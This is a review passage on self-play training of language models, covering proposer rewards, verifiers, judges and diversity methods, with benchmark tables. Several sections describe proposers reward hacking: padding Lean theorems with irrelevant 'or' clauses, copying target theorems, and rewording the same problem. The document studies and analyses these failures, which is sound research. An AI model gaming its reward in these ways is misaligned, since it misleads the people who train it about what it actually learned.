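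Discarding correct solutions did almost no harm as long as enough remained to fill the set. The same mistake is more harmful under GRPO, because it penalises the model for a correct answer. A strict verifier must therefore recognise correct answers reliably, even though a strict filter can reject good candidates with little harm.

### How general the result is

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) presents the result as a rule that self-play collapses by default if either the filter or the reward's link to the truth fails. This rule overstates the evidence, some of which contradicts it. The filtered runs rewarded for agreement did not collapse, and neither did the unfiltered runs with true answers in the artificial language.

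*Survive or Collapse* used a single 4-billion-parameter model, apparently with one run per setting. In both training tasks, the model has to give the output of a program. Python accuracy fell from 14% to below 1% in all four unfiltered runs, which is unlikely to be chance, so the result is convincing for this setup. The finer claims, such as the exact leak rate at which accuracy collapses, are much less certain.

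Other models may also respond differently. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one comparison they report, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the marks for 40% of questions were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Training without a filter does not always end in collapse. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's filter, its scores fell but did not collapse. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a slowly changing copy of the model sees a generated answer and guides the model, which does not see the answer. Training on all the generated problems raised the score by 5.2 points, and two filters added another 2.7 and 2.3.

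A filter can also fail to prevent a decline. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) tested four kinds of filter on code models repeatedly retrained on their own output, and none prevented collapse in every model family. Without a filter, StarCoder2-3B's score on a coding benchmark fell from 27.4% to 10.4% in five rounds. Keeping only code that compiled led to an even lower score, because code can compile and still do the wrong thing.

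## How the proposer is rewarded, and how it games the reward

An admission filter can reject broken problems, but it doesn't measure whether the valid ones are worth practising. Whether the proposer learns to write useful problems depends mainly on its reward. Researchers have tried three kinds of reward. In the table, s is the solver's solve rate on a problem and q is a judge's quality score.

| What the reward measures | Basic formula | Real data it needs |
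|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1 | None |
| Difficulty and quality | (1 − s) × q | Real problems to compare with, if the judge scores relevance |
| Benefit to the solver | Accuracy on real problems after practice, minus accuracy before | Real problems with known answers |

Absolute Zero uses the first formula. R-Zero uses a similar reward, which peaks when half of the solver's answers agree. These rewards take little extra compute because the solver has to attempt the problems anyway. But a problem can have a low solve rate because it needs an idea that the solver is only beginning to learn, or just because it is long, muddled or full of irrelevant conditions, and the reward is the same either way.

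### A hard problem that teaches little

Suppose the solver is learning to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The solver can already prove that x + 1 > 4 for every number x > 3. The proposer turns this into a longer theorem: for every number x > 3, at least one of x² < 2x, x + 1 > 4 and x² + 7 < 6x is true.

An "or" statement is true if any of its parts is true. Here the first part is always false, and the third is false for large numbers such as 10. The easy way to prove the theorem is to prove only the middle part. Suppose the solver wastes most of its attempts on the other parts and succeeds once in eight. The proposer's reward is then 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, the same as for a valuable lemma with that solve rate. Training reinforces the one correct proof, but the solver learns little from it except which part of this theorem to prove.

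This is reward hacking, although it requires no intention to cheat. Training reinforces whatever lowered the solve rate without bringing it to zero, and adding clutter is an easy way to do that. The cluttered problems pass a filter that checks only validity, because the theorems are true and the proofs are correct.

### Adding a judge

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this behaviour in long training runs and added a judge to prevent it. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, mostly machine translations of problems from school to undergraduate level. They selected these from a larger collection by removing the easiest theorems and those that other models could disprove or judged unprovable.

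Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on Lean. Separate copies take three roles:

1. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver attempts every target theorem and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The judge, called the Guide, scores each new theorem. It does not train during the run.

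The Guide rates the new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant conditions (1) or not (0). The quality score is

q = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The proposer's reward is (1 − s) × q, but it earns nothing for theorems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% in each batch.

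The reward multiplies a score based on the solve rate by a quality score, so a zero in either gives a reward of zero. A lemma that is directly useful for its target (relevance 4), with a simple conclusion and no redundant conditions, has a quality score of 7. At a solve rate of one in eight, it earns 0.875 × 7 = 6.1. The "or" theorem above earns nothing at the same solve rate, because it has three unrelated parts, which the rubric puts at complexity 3 or 4.

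The Guide, which judges the proposer's problems, had more outside help than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its ratings in the right format only 55% of the time. They also developed its rubric by reading the problems from a long test run, identifying flaws and instructing the Guide to mark them down. The rubric therefore covers the tricks that people had already noticed, and a proposer could find others. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require a Guide that also learns.

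### Training without the judge

Without the Guide's score in the reward, the proposer's theorems changed sharply after about 4 million generations (single outputs from the model). The share with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the targets. The solver got far more usable practice from these theorems than it had with the Guide, but it proved fewer targets.

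The effect on the final result was much smaller than the change in the problems. Bailey and colleagues measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of target theorems proved at least once so far, and fitted this curve to it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of generations, R₀ the starting solve rate and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which half the gain has occurred, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. When the main curve was refitted to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the fit's uncertainty. The run with the Guide was ahead throughout, which is better evidence that the Guide helped.

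Showing the proposer unsolved target theorems mattered more. In another run, the proposer wrote theorems from any area of mathematics and was rewarded only for their difficulty. Many were hard for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than with plain reinforcement learning. Rewarding difficulty gave most of the benefit when the proposer was also shown a target.

A proposer that was never trained did better than plain reinforcement learning but worse than one trained without a Guide, even though the trained one gamed its reward. The untrained proposer had no reward to game, but it couldn't adapt as the solver improved, and the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote. In the Absolute Zero experiments, training the proposer made only a small difference, perhaps because those runs were too short for the solver to exhaust an untrained proposer's problems.

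The solver's training method can also leave the proposer with little reward to learn from. Bailey and colleagues tried training the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. The solver's outputs became nearly identical across attempts, so most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, where the proposer earns no reward. Self-play then reached about the same ceiling as CISPO alone. The main runs avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved in at most half its attempts.

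The closest predecessor to Self-Guided Self-Play is STP, a self-play method for Lean that Dong and Ma introduced in 2025. Its proposer starts from theorems the solver has already proved, instead of unsolved ones. Bailey and colleagues ran STP's code on the same targets, and Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million generations. The methods also differ in how the solver trains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proposer's reward.

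### Scores on the training targets

The main result of Self-Guided Self-Play is a fitted ceiling 7% above that of the best plain reinforcement learning method. After 4 million generations, plain reinforcement learning had left 1,346 of the 3,323 theorems unproved. Self-play proved almost 10% of those within 8 million generations. The 10% figure overstates self-play's advantage, because self-play had twice as many generations and because the theorems were those that one particular run had failed to prove, some of which another run of plain reinforcement learning would probably prove.

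The paper also claims that the 7-billion-parameter model overtook a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. After 6.3 million generations, or about 200 rounds, the smaller model had proved more of the targets than the larger one did with four attempts at each. By then the smaller model had attempted every theorem about 1,600 times and trained on its successes. The result shows that long practice on a set of problems can help a model solve more of them, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at proving theorems in general.

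All of these scores count theorems from training. Bailey and colleagues report no held-out test, so their experiments show that self-play can help a model prove the theorems it is working on, but not that it gets better at new ones. The first result may be enough for someone who wants these particular theorems proved. The training set contained no proofs for the model to copy, and Lean checked every success. The chance of proving a target within eight attempts also rose steadily, so repeated luck alone doesn't explain the growth in the cumulative score.

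*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) reports results for both training targets and new problems. The task is to write Rust programs and prove them correct with Verus, a tool that checks a program against a formal specification. A single 3-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the specifications and then solves them. The proposer earns 1 if exactly one of eight attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the true solve rate is p, the expected reward is 8p(1−p)⁷, which peaks at 0.39 when p is one in eight and falls to 0.03 when p is one half. This reward therefore favours harder problems than Absolute Zero's does.

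The proposer needs real specifications as starting points. Before the main training, the model went through several rounds of fine-tuning, partly on its own verified solutions, because it originally solved only 0.4% of the main benchmark. Yang then trained it in two ways. In the first, the proposer started from the specifications of the test problems. In the second, it started only from those in Dafny2Verus, which left the other two benchmarks as held-out tests.

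| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained from Dafny2Verus only | Trained from the tests' own specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus (241 problems) | 26.6% | – | 81.5% |
| MBPP (74 problems) | 8.8% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| HumanEval (73 problems) | 6.2% | 17.2% | 19.2% |

Much of the drop from 81.5% on the training targets to 36.2% and 17.2% in transfer comes from comparing different benchmarks. Access to the test specifications added about 8 points on MBPP and 2 on HumanEval, so most of the improvement on both appeared without training on their problems. These are single runs on small tests, and the transfer result is not strictly held out because three MBPP specifications had appeared in the earlier fine-tuning data.

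Some of the gain might also have come without training the proposer. PSV, an earlier self-play method that does not train its proposer, reached 25.3% on MBPP and 16.2% on HumanEval with the same starting model and transfer setting. The gap between the two methods on HumanEval is less than one problem. PSV also trains its solver differently and includes a worked example in the prompt.

Yang tested this more directly by stopping training of the proposer role in a run on the target problems. For about 100 steps, the run kept pace with the one in which the proposer was still trained, but it levelled off by step 300 and was 14.4 points behind on Dafny2Verus at step 499. This agrees with the frozen-proposer run in Lean, although both are single runs.

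Yang argues against giving partial rewards for good form. In early experiments, rewards for features such as a complete code block or a required clause repeatedly made the model worse. Yang prefers to use checks of form only to reject bad outputs, and to reward only verified success. The Guide may avoid the problem because a tidy theorem that the solver can't prove still gets no reward. However, the early experiments were not a controlled comparison, and neither project tried the other's reward.

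### Paying for measured progress

A judge can be wrong about which problems are useful. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOAR, a method that instead measures whether practice on the proposer's problems makes the solver better at real ones, and rewards the proposer when it does.

The real problems were competition maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Plain RLVR makes little progress on such problems because almost every group of attempts is entirely wrong. Sundaram and colleagues found 719 of them in the MATH benchmark and 1,428 in another collection, HARP. They used half of each set for training and kept the other half for testing. Each round has four steps:

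1. The proposer writes 256 problems with answers, in four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems. All the problems in a set earn the same reward, which is the average gain in accuracy over the solver before practice.
4. The copies are normally temporary. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new solver.

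The measurement is noisy, since one extra correct answer out of 64 raises the score by 1.6 points, more than the threshold for replacing the solver. Averaging over four copies reduces the noise but takes more computation. The proposer's input never includes the hard problems. Its instructions list only general topics such as algebra and geometry, so all its information about the target comes through the reward.

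To test the problems, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh model on the hard training problems plus the sets that had led to a new solver. The table gives pass@32 on the held-out hard problems. OlympiadBench had no role in training the proposer.

| Problems added to the hard ones | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 128 from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
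| 128–256 from SOAR, trained on MATH | 18.9% | – | 10.6% |
| 128–256 from SOAR, trained on HARP | – | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| All 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

SOAR's problems nearly doubled pass@32 on MATH, and the gain on OlympiadBench is good evidence that they were useful beyond the set used for the reward. Plain training with four times as many attempts per problem reached only 12.4% on MATH. But the model remained very weak on these problems, and its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%. Failing 128 times also doesn't mean that a problem was impossible for the model, since the untrained model solved 7.5% of the held-out MATH problems when given 32 fresh attempts at each.

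The difficulty reward did worse on average, but its results varied widely. One of the three proposers trained with it wrote problems that gave the solver little or no help on any benchmark, while others wrote effective ones. Problems from an untrained proposer also worked well in some runs. The main advantage of rewarding measured progress in these experiments may therefore be that it gives more consistent results.

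A random 128 human-written problems from MATH helped more than SOAR's problems on two of the three benchmarks and almost as much on the third. Using them also took much less computing time, because each SOAR run occupied 32 high-end GPUs for two days or more. SOAR makes most sense when people have hard problems with known answers but no supply of easier ones. It was tested on a small model, although in *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* Sundaram mentions newer results with 8-billion-parameter models that show the same pattern.

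### Useful problems with wrong answers

SOAR has no verifier for the proposer's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 63% of the collected problems to be well posed, but only 33% to have a fully correct answer. The proposer rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers more often, at 55%, but its problems helped the solver less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure matters more than its answer for a solver that has stopped making progress. The difficulty-rewarded problems were also much more alike, which may also explain why they helped less.

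Rewarding the proposer for the student's measured progress doesn't guarantee sensible problems either. In one problem that SOAR produced, the task is to find the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), and the stated answer is 2. The equation only defines a function, so the question has no answer. A problem like this could still receive the full reward given to its set of 64 if the other 63 were useful.

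Some of the benefit may come from practice in formatting answers. The solver earned a small reward for putting a wrong answer in the required box, and nothing if it left out the box. Sundaram and colleagues argue that format can't be the main explanation, because the untrained proposer's problems passed the same format checks but helped less reliably. But those checks applied to the problems, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from practice in boxing answers and how much from practice in mathematics.

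### Estimating progress from gradients

Training 16 copies of the solver in every round is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit of a problem from gradients instead. A gradient records how the model's error on a solution would change with a small change to each of its parameters. If a practice problem and a real problem have similar gradients, a training step that reduces the error on one should also reduce it on the other. For a small step of size η,

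reduction in error on the real problems ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

where g is the gradient for the practice problem and g_ref is the average gradient for a reference set of real problems. The dot multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results.

The method's reward is the cosine of the angle between a problem's gradient, g, and the reference gradient, g_ref. It is calculated as (g · g_ref) ÷ (|g| × |g_ref|) and ranges from −1 to 1. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents a problem from earning more just because its gradient is large. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A problem with the gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the reference and a cosine of 0.6. A problem with the gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 but earns the higher reward, because it points in the same direction as the reference and its cosine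 is 1. Only problems that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all can earn this reward.

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's code tasks and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder model. The reference set was 32 problems from the MATH training set with worked solutions, which neither the proposer nor the solver saw. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of training.

| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Maths |
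|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None, only the solver role trained | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Gradient alignment beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths. The coding gain is small but fairly consistent. The maths gain is less certain, because its standard error across runs is about 1.8 points. Computing the gradients also increases the GPU time for a run from 71 to 95 hours. With both methods limited to 69 GPU-hours, the advantage in maths falls to 0.7 points.

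*CompassPlay* calls the maths tests "out-of-domain" because the solver practised only on code. But the proposer's reward for each code problem depended on maths solutions, and one of the five tests, MATH500, comes from the same benchmark as those solutions. Absolute Zero's reward didn't use maths solutions. The *CompassPlay* paper doesn't include a run that also trained the solver directly on the 32 maths problems, which would show whether gradients are a good way to use them.

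The difficulty reward shows no benefit in maths here, since training the solver role alone did slightly better. That comparison comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the original Absolute Zero experiments, where training the proposer had only a small effect.

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with a new implementation of SOAR. After 20 rounds and 109 GPU-hours, the model trained with this implementation scored lower in both coding and maths than it had before training. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because the new implementation changed five parts of the method and SOAR originally ran for up to 200 rounds. The run does illustrate how coarse the reward is. The 256 problems in each round received only two to four different reward values, so useless problems often received as much reward as useful ones.

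### Copying the target

Rewarding gradient alignment led to a new kind of reward hacking in Lean, in which the proposer copied theorems. The experiment used the same 3,323 theorems as Self-Guided Self-Play but had no worked solutions for reference. Instead, the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward depended on how closely the gradient of the new theorem's proof matched the gradient of the old theorem's proof. The surest way to match the gradient was to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were close copies of the ones it had received. In an earlier check at round 39, 78% were identical apart from the names of variables and theorems.

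The fix was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap in wording between the two theorems. An exact copy then gets no reward, and copying fell below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 when the proposer was rewarded for difficulty alone. With the new reward, it reached 2,010 using 40% fewer GPU-hours, but each method was run only once, so this reduction may not hold up. Rewarding novelty without alignment did worse than rewarding difficulty, so different wording was not enough to make a theorem useful.

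The proposer could copy because it saw the problem that determined its reward. In the coding experiment, it never saw the reference set. SOAR also hides its hard problems from the proposer, and Sundaram and colleagues noticed in early tests that a proposer given sample questions often copied them. Self-Guided Self-Play shows the proposer the target, but its rubric gives a relevance score of zero to a theorem that repeats the target. The risk of copying is hard to remove entirely because a proposer needs some information about the target to write relevant problems.

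### Problems that became too easy or too hard

A loop can fail even when the proposer isn't gaming its reward. Allen and Stäblein, in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a Stanford course report, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. A program checked both the solver's answers and whether each new puzzle had a solution. The main version rewarded the proposer with

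reward = max(0, 1 − 2.5 × |s − 0.4|)

which peaks at a solve rate of 40% and is zero at 0% and 80%.

An earlier version gave the proposer a fixed reward for any solve rate between 5% and 75%. With large updates to the proposer, the puzzles became so easy that the solver got almost all of them right. The proposer's reward fell to zero, which left it with no signal for making the puzzles harder again. With the new reward and smaller updates, the puzzles became hard instead, and the solver succeeded on only 17% of its attempts even in the steps that produced usable puzzles.

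The proposer received no reward in 71% of steps because of a programming error. The code trained on puzzles in multiples of eight and discarded any left over, so a step with seven solvable puzzles lost all seven. The proposer also had difficulty writing solvable puzzles. Even after fine-tuning on about 400,000 examples, it wrote almost every puzzle in the correct format, but only about 20% had a solution.

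The faulty run nevertheless solved 51.5% of the test puzzles on a single attempt, close to the 54.7% from plain reinforcement learning, with about a sixth as many training samples. Half of its practice puzzles came from a fixed set, which probably explains much of its success. After Allen and Stäblein corrected the error, the solve rate on new puzzles rose to around the intended 40%, but the best test score was only 45.5%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 50 test puzzles and one run per version. Judged by its test score, the faulty run looked like a success for self-play. The fact that the proposer had contributed very little was visible only in the records of valid puzzles and solve rates.

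## Loss of variety in generated problems

Rewarding a proposer for difficulty does little to encourage new kinds of problem. Once the proposer finds a problem that the solver gets right about half the time, the easiest way to keep earning the reward is to reword it. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share wording, but a proposer can avoid the penalty by changing the story and keeping the mathematics.

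### Three stories and one equation

Consider these questions:

1. A café has 20 tables, some for two people and some for four, and 64 seats in all. How many tables seat four?
2. A school sells 20 raffle tickets for $64. Children pay $2 and adults pay $4. How many adults bought one?
3. A pump fills a 64-litre tank in 20 minutes, first at 2 litres a minute and then at 4. How long does it run at the higher speed?

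A model may write story problems that share few words but all reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 64, with the answer always 12. A thousand such problems would give the solver practice in reading stories and solving one pair of equations, but would teach it nothing about geometry or probability, which a held-out benchmark may also test.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured the loss of variety in R-Zero's training questions. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, sort 200 questions from each round by mathematical set-up and task. The five most common types made up 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

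R-Zero's word-based grouping split the most common question type in the fifth round into 22 clusters. A question's penalty equals its cluster's share of the batch, so splitting a type greatly reduces the penalty for repetition. If a type fills a third of a batch, each of its questions should lose 0.33, but each loses only 0.015 if the type is split evenly over 22 clusters.

### A memory of earlier problems

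*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, February 2026) calls this problem the "diversity illusion" and distinguishes two forms. In the surface form, differently worded questions need the same reasoning. In the local form, questions look varied within a batch but repeat those from earlier rounds. R-Zero's penalty does not check for repetition across rounds.

R-Diverse detects repeated skills by comparing solutions instead of wording. A 7-billion-parameter coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral variable names and the numbers moved out of the main code. A second model converts the program into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the programs are. The café, raffle and pump questions should all produce nearly the same program.

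R-Diverse also stores the vectors of earlier questions that passed the difficulty filter. Each new question then receives a memory penalty:

penalty = ½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first term penalises a copy of one earlier question, and the second penalises a question from an area that the proposer has already covered heavily. With a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is large because the reward for difficulty is at most 0.5 here. The solver also practises on old problems, which make up 30% of its training set.

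The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks. R-Zero's scores for the first four rounds come from Huang and colleagues, and its scores for the fifth come from *R-Diverse*.

| Model | Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Diverse | 42.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
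| Qwen3-8B-Base | R-Zero | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | R-Diverse | 49.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's decline, but its average scores make its improvement look steadier than it was. In the fourth round, the smaller model's AIME 2025 score rose from 6.3% to 16.0%, while its average on the other six benchmarks fell from 58.1 to 57.6.

The gains outside mathematics stopped earlier. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 31.5 after three rounds and 31.4 after five. R-Zero averaged 29.8, but the higher MMLU-Pro score in the ICLR version of its paper would raise that to 31.2 and nearly close the gap. The larger model averaged 35.5, about two points above R-Zero.

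*R-Diverse* also reports that the share of questions GPT-4o judged to be repeats of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. These opposite trends are more informative than the levels, which are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt.

### Novelty from the solver's point of view

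*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty by what the solver has already practised. A small detector learns to recognise past training problems from the solver's internal representations of them. The proposer earns extra reward for problems that the detector doesn't recognise. Two word problems with different stories but the same equation should therefore count as repeats if the solver represents them similarly.

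In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt both methods from their published descriptions and compared them with R-Zero and their own method, R-Quest. The table gives each method's best average score in five rounds on seven maths, two coding and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Field | Before | R-Zero | OCNR | R-Diverse | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
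| Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths | 46.2 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Coding | 58.8 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General | 28.8 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Maths | 24.9 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Coding | 13.7 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| OctoThinker-3B | General | 8.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 15.5 |

R-Diverse beat R-Zero in maths by 3.5 points in its own paper, but by only 0.7 in these reruns. OCNR gained half a point on one model and lost slightly on the other. The reruns may understate both methods, since the researchers were presenting a rival method and did not have the original OCNR code. The comparison also covers only peak scores, whereas both methods are mainly meant to prevent a later decline.

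### Counting kinds of question

A researcher who wants to count the different questions in a set has to decide when two questions count as different. The Vendi score avoids a fixed cut-off. It starts from a table of the similarities between all n questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … add up to 1, and the score is

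Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Three identical questions score 1, and three unrelated ones score 3. If two are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.9. A set's score is the number of completely unrelated questions that would be equally varied. The score depends on how the researcher measures similarity. The three story problems above would score close to 1 if compared by their solution programs, and higher if compared by wording.

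Yu and colleagues (November 2026) used this score to study the effect of seed examples, having models write 1,000 requests in each condition. Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 (12.0) and GPT-5.5 (11.1) produced the most varied sets. Even these sets were only about as varied as a dozen unrelated requests, and this was without any self-play training, which could narrow a model's output further.

The seeds were the 175 human-written tasks from Self-Instruct, which score 20.0 for variety. Writing new requests from a few seeds at a time, or repeatedly rewriting one seed, gave about as much variety as the seed set. Using the whole set as the seed gave a score of 29.1. The comparison with 20.0 somewhat favours the generated requests, because a set of 1,000 has more room for variety than a set of 175. The experiment didn't train a solver on the requests, so it doesn't show whether one would learn more from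 the varied ones.

Average dissimilarity can hide duplicates. *GASP* (2026), a self-play method for coding, tracks the average dissimilarity between new problems and all earlier ones. An exact copy of one of 1,000 earlier problems would score 0.999 if it were unrelated to the rest. R-Diverse guards against this by using the highest similarity as well as the average.

### Blocking part of the vocabulary

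In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (April 2026), Dineen, RRV and colleagues restrict what the proposer can write but don't change its reward. Before each batch, they block a new random 15% or 25% of the tokens in its vocabulary, sparing those it needs for formatting, so the proposer can't rely on a fixed phrase. They do this both when training the proposer and when it writes problems for the solver. The rest of the loop follows R-Zero, except that the solver's reward depends on matching the proposer's stated answer.

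Without blocking, the proposer stagnated almost immediately. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average agreement on the proposer's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so most questions became too easy to pass the filter. One late question was how many batches Sarah needs for 60 cookies if she has five trays that hold 12 each. The Vendi score also stopped changing after the second round.

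Self-BLEU, a common measure of repeated word sequences, stayed flat throughout the run despite this change. So did the share of questions far in meaning from every question in earlier rounds. Comparing meanings instead of words is therefore not always enough to detect stagnation.

With 25% of tokens blocked, Self-BLEU fell by about half and the Vendi score was about 15 higher at both model sizes. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after five rounds, over three runs.

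| Model | Before | No blocking | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% raised the larger model's average by 4.4 points, but 3.7 of those points came from AMC and the two AIME tests, where scores are noisy. The AMC score without blocking, for example, was 40.8 with a standard error of 7.7. On MATH500, blocking lowered the score by 1.8 points.

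Dineen and colleagues also tested the larger model outside mathematics. With blocking, it scored 10.1 points higher than without it on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, 5.0 higher on medical exam questions and 2.1 higher on graduate-level questions. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading, it scored 4.5 points lower and ended below the untrained model. This is some of the better evidence of distant transfer, but besides affecting variety, blocking raised the number of problems in the intended difficulty range from 510 to 1,408, so the solver had more suitable practice.

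### Learnable information

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation of why these loops stall. They argue that the proposer and solver both draw on the same pretrained weights, so writing more problems doesn't by itself give the solver anything new to learn. The solver keeps improving only if each round supplies more structure that it can learn.

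They measure this structure with "epiplexity". Of all the predictors that fit within a given model size and computing budget, take the one that minimises

length of the predictor + length of the data when encoded with it

The length of that predictor is the epiplexity, and the second term is the part that still looks random. Repeated zeros and coin flips both have low epiplexity, the zeros because a very short predictor captures them and the coin flips because no predictor helps. Useful problems should lie between these extremes.

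Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data. For each token, they compare the number of bits needed to encode it when it first appears in training with the number needed after training. If the token's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the number falls from 3 bits to 1, which adds 2 bits to the total.

In experiments using Absolute Zero's three tasks, induction problems contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction problems. This agrees with the large drop in maths scores when Zhao and colleagues removed induction. During continued self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the solver eventually got worse.

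The basic premise is hard to dispute, since a solver can't learn from data that contains nothing it can absorb. But the argument depends on the supply of new material increasing, and a steady supply could also keep a solver improving. Liu and colleagues don't compare their stalled loop with one that kept improving, so the fluctuation doesn't show that a rising supply is necessary.

The premise that everything comes from the weights is also weaker when a program checks the answers, because an interpreter can correct mistakes in tracing code that the model might not have corrected alone. Epiplexity measures what a model learns by predicting text, whereas RLVR teaches the solver through rewards for its own answers. Liu and colleagues caution that some learnable structure may be useless for the task and that the measure is not yet widely validated.

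Vocabulary dropout partly tests whether more varied questions produce a better solver. Blocking 25% of tokens raised epiplexity by about 35%, and the larger solver improved, but the smaller one got worse. Greater variety therefore doesn't guarantee a better solver, although blocking also made the proposer's answers less accurate, which may have contributed to the smaller solver's decline.

### Separating variety from difficulty and correctness

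None of these studies changes variety while holding both difficulty and correctness constant, so none shows that variety itself causes better transfer. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and rewards the proposer for writing questions in neglected groups. The method beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on AMC and 3.7 on Minerva, but it also raised the target solve rate to 75% and restarted the proposer from the latest solver each round. Mishra claims only that wider coverage "is associated with" better generalisation.

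In the closest test, Dineen and colleagues controlled for correctness. They took the final questions from their 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. Training on questions written with blocking gave an average score of 41.3 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for questions written without it. This suggests that blocking led to better questions, apart from any effect of wrong answers in the original loop.

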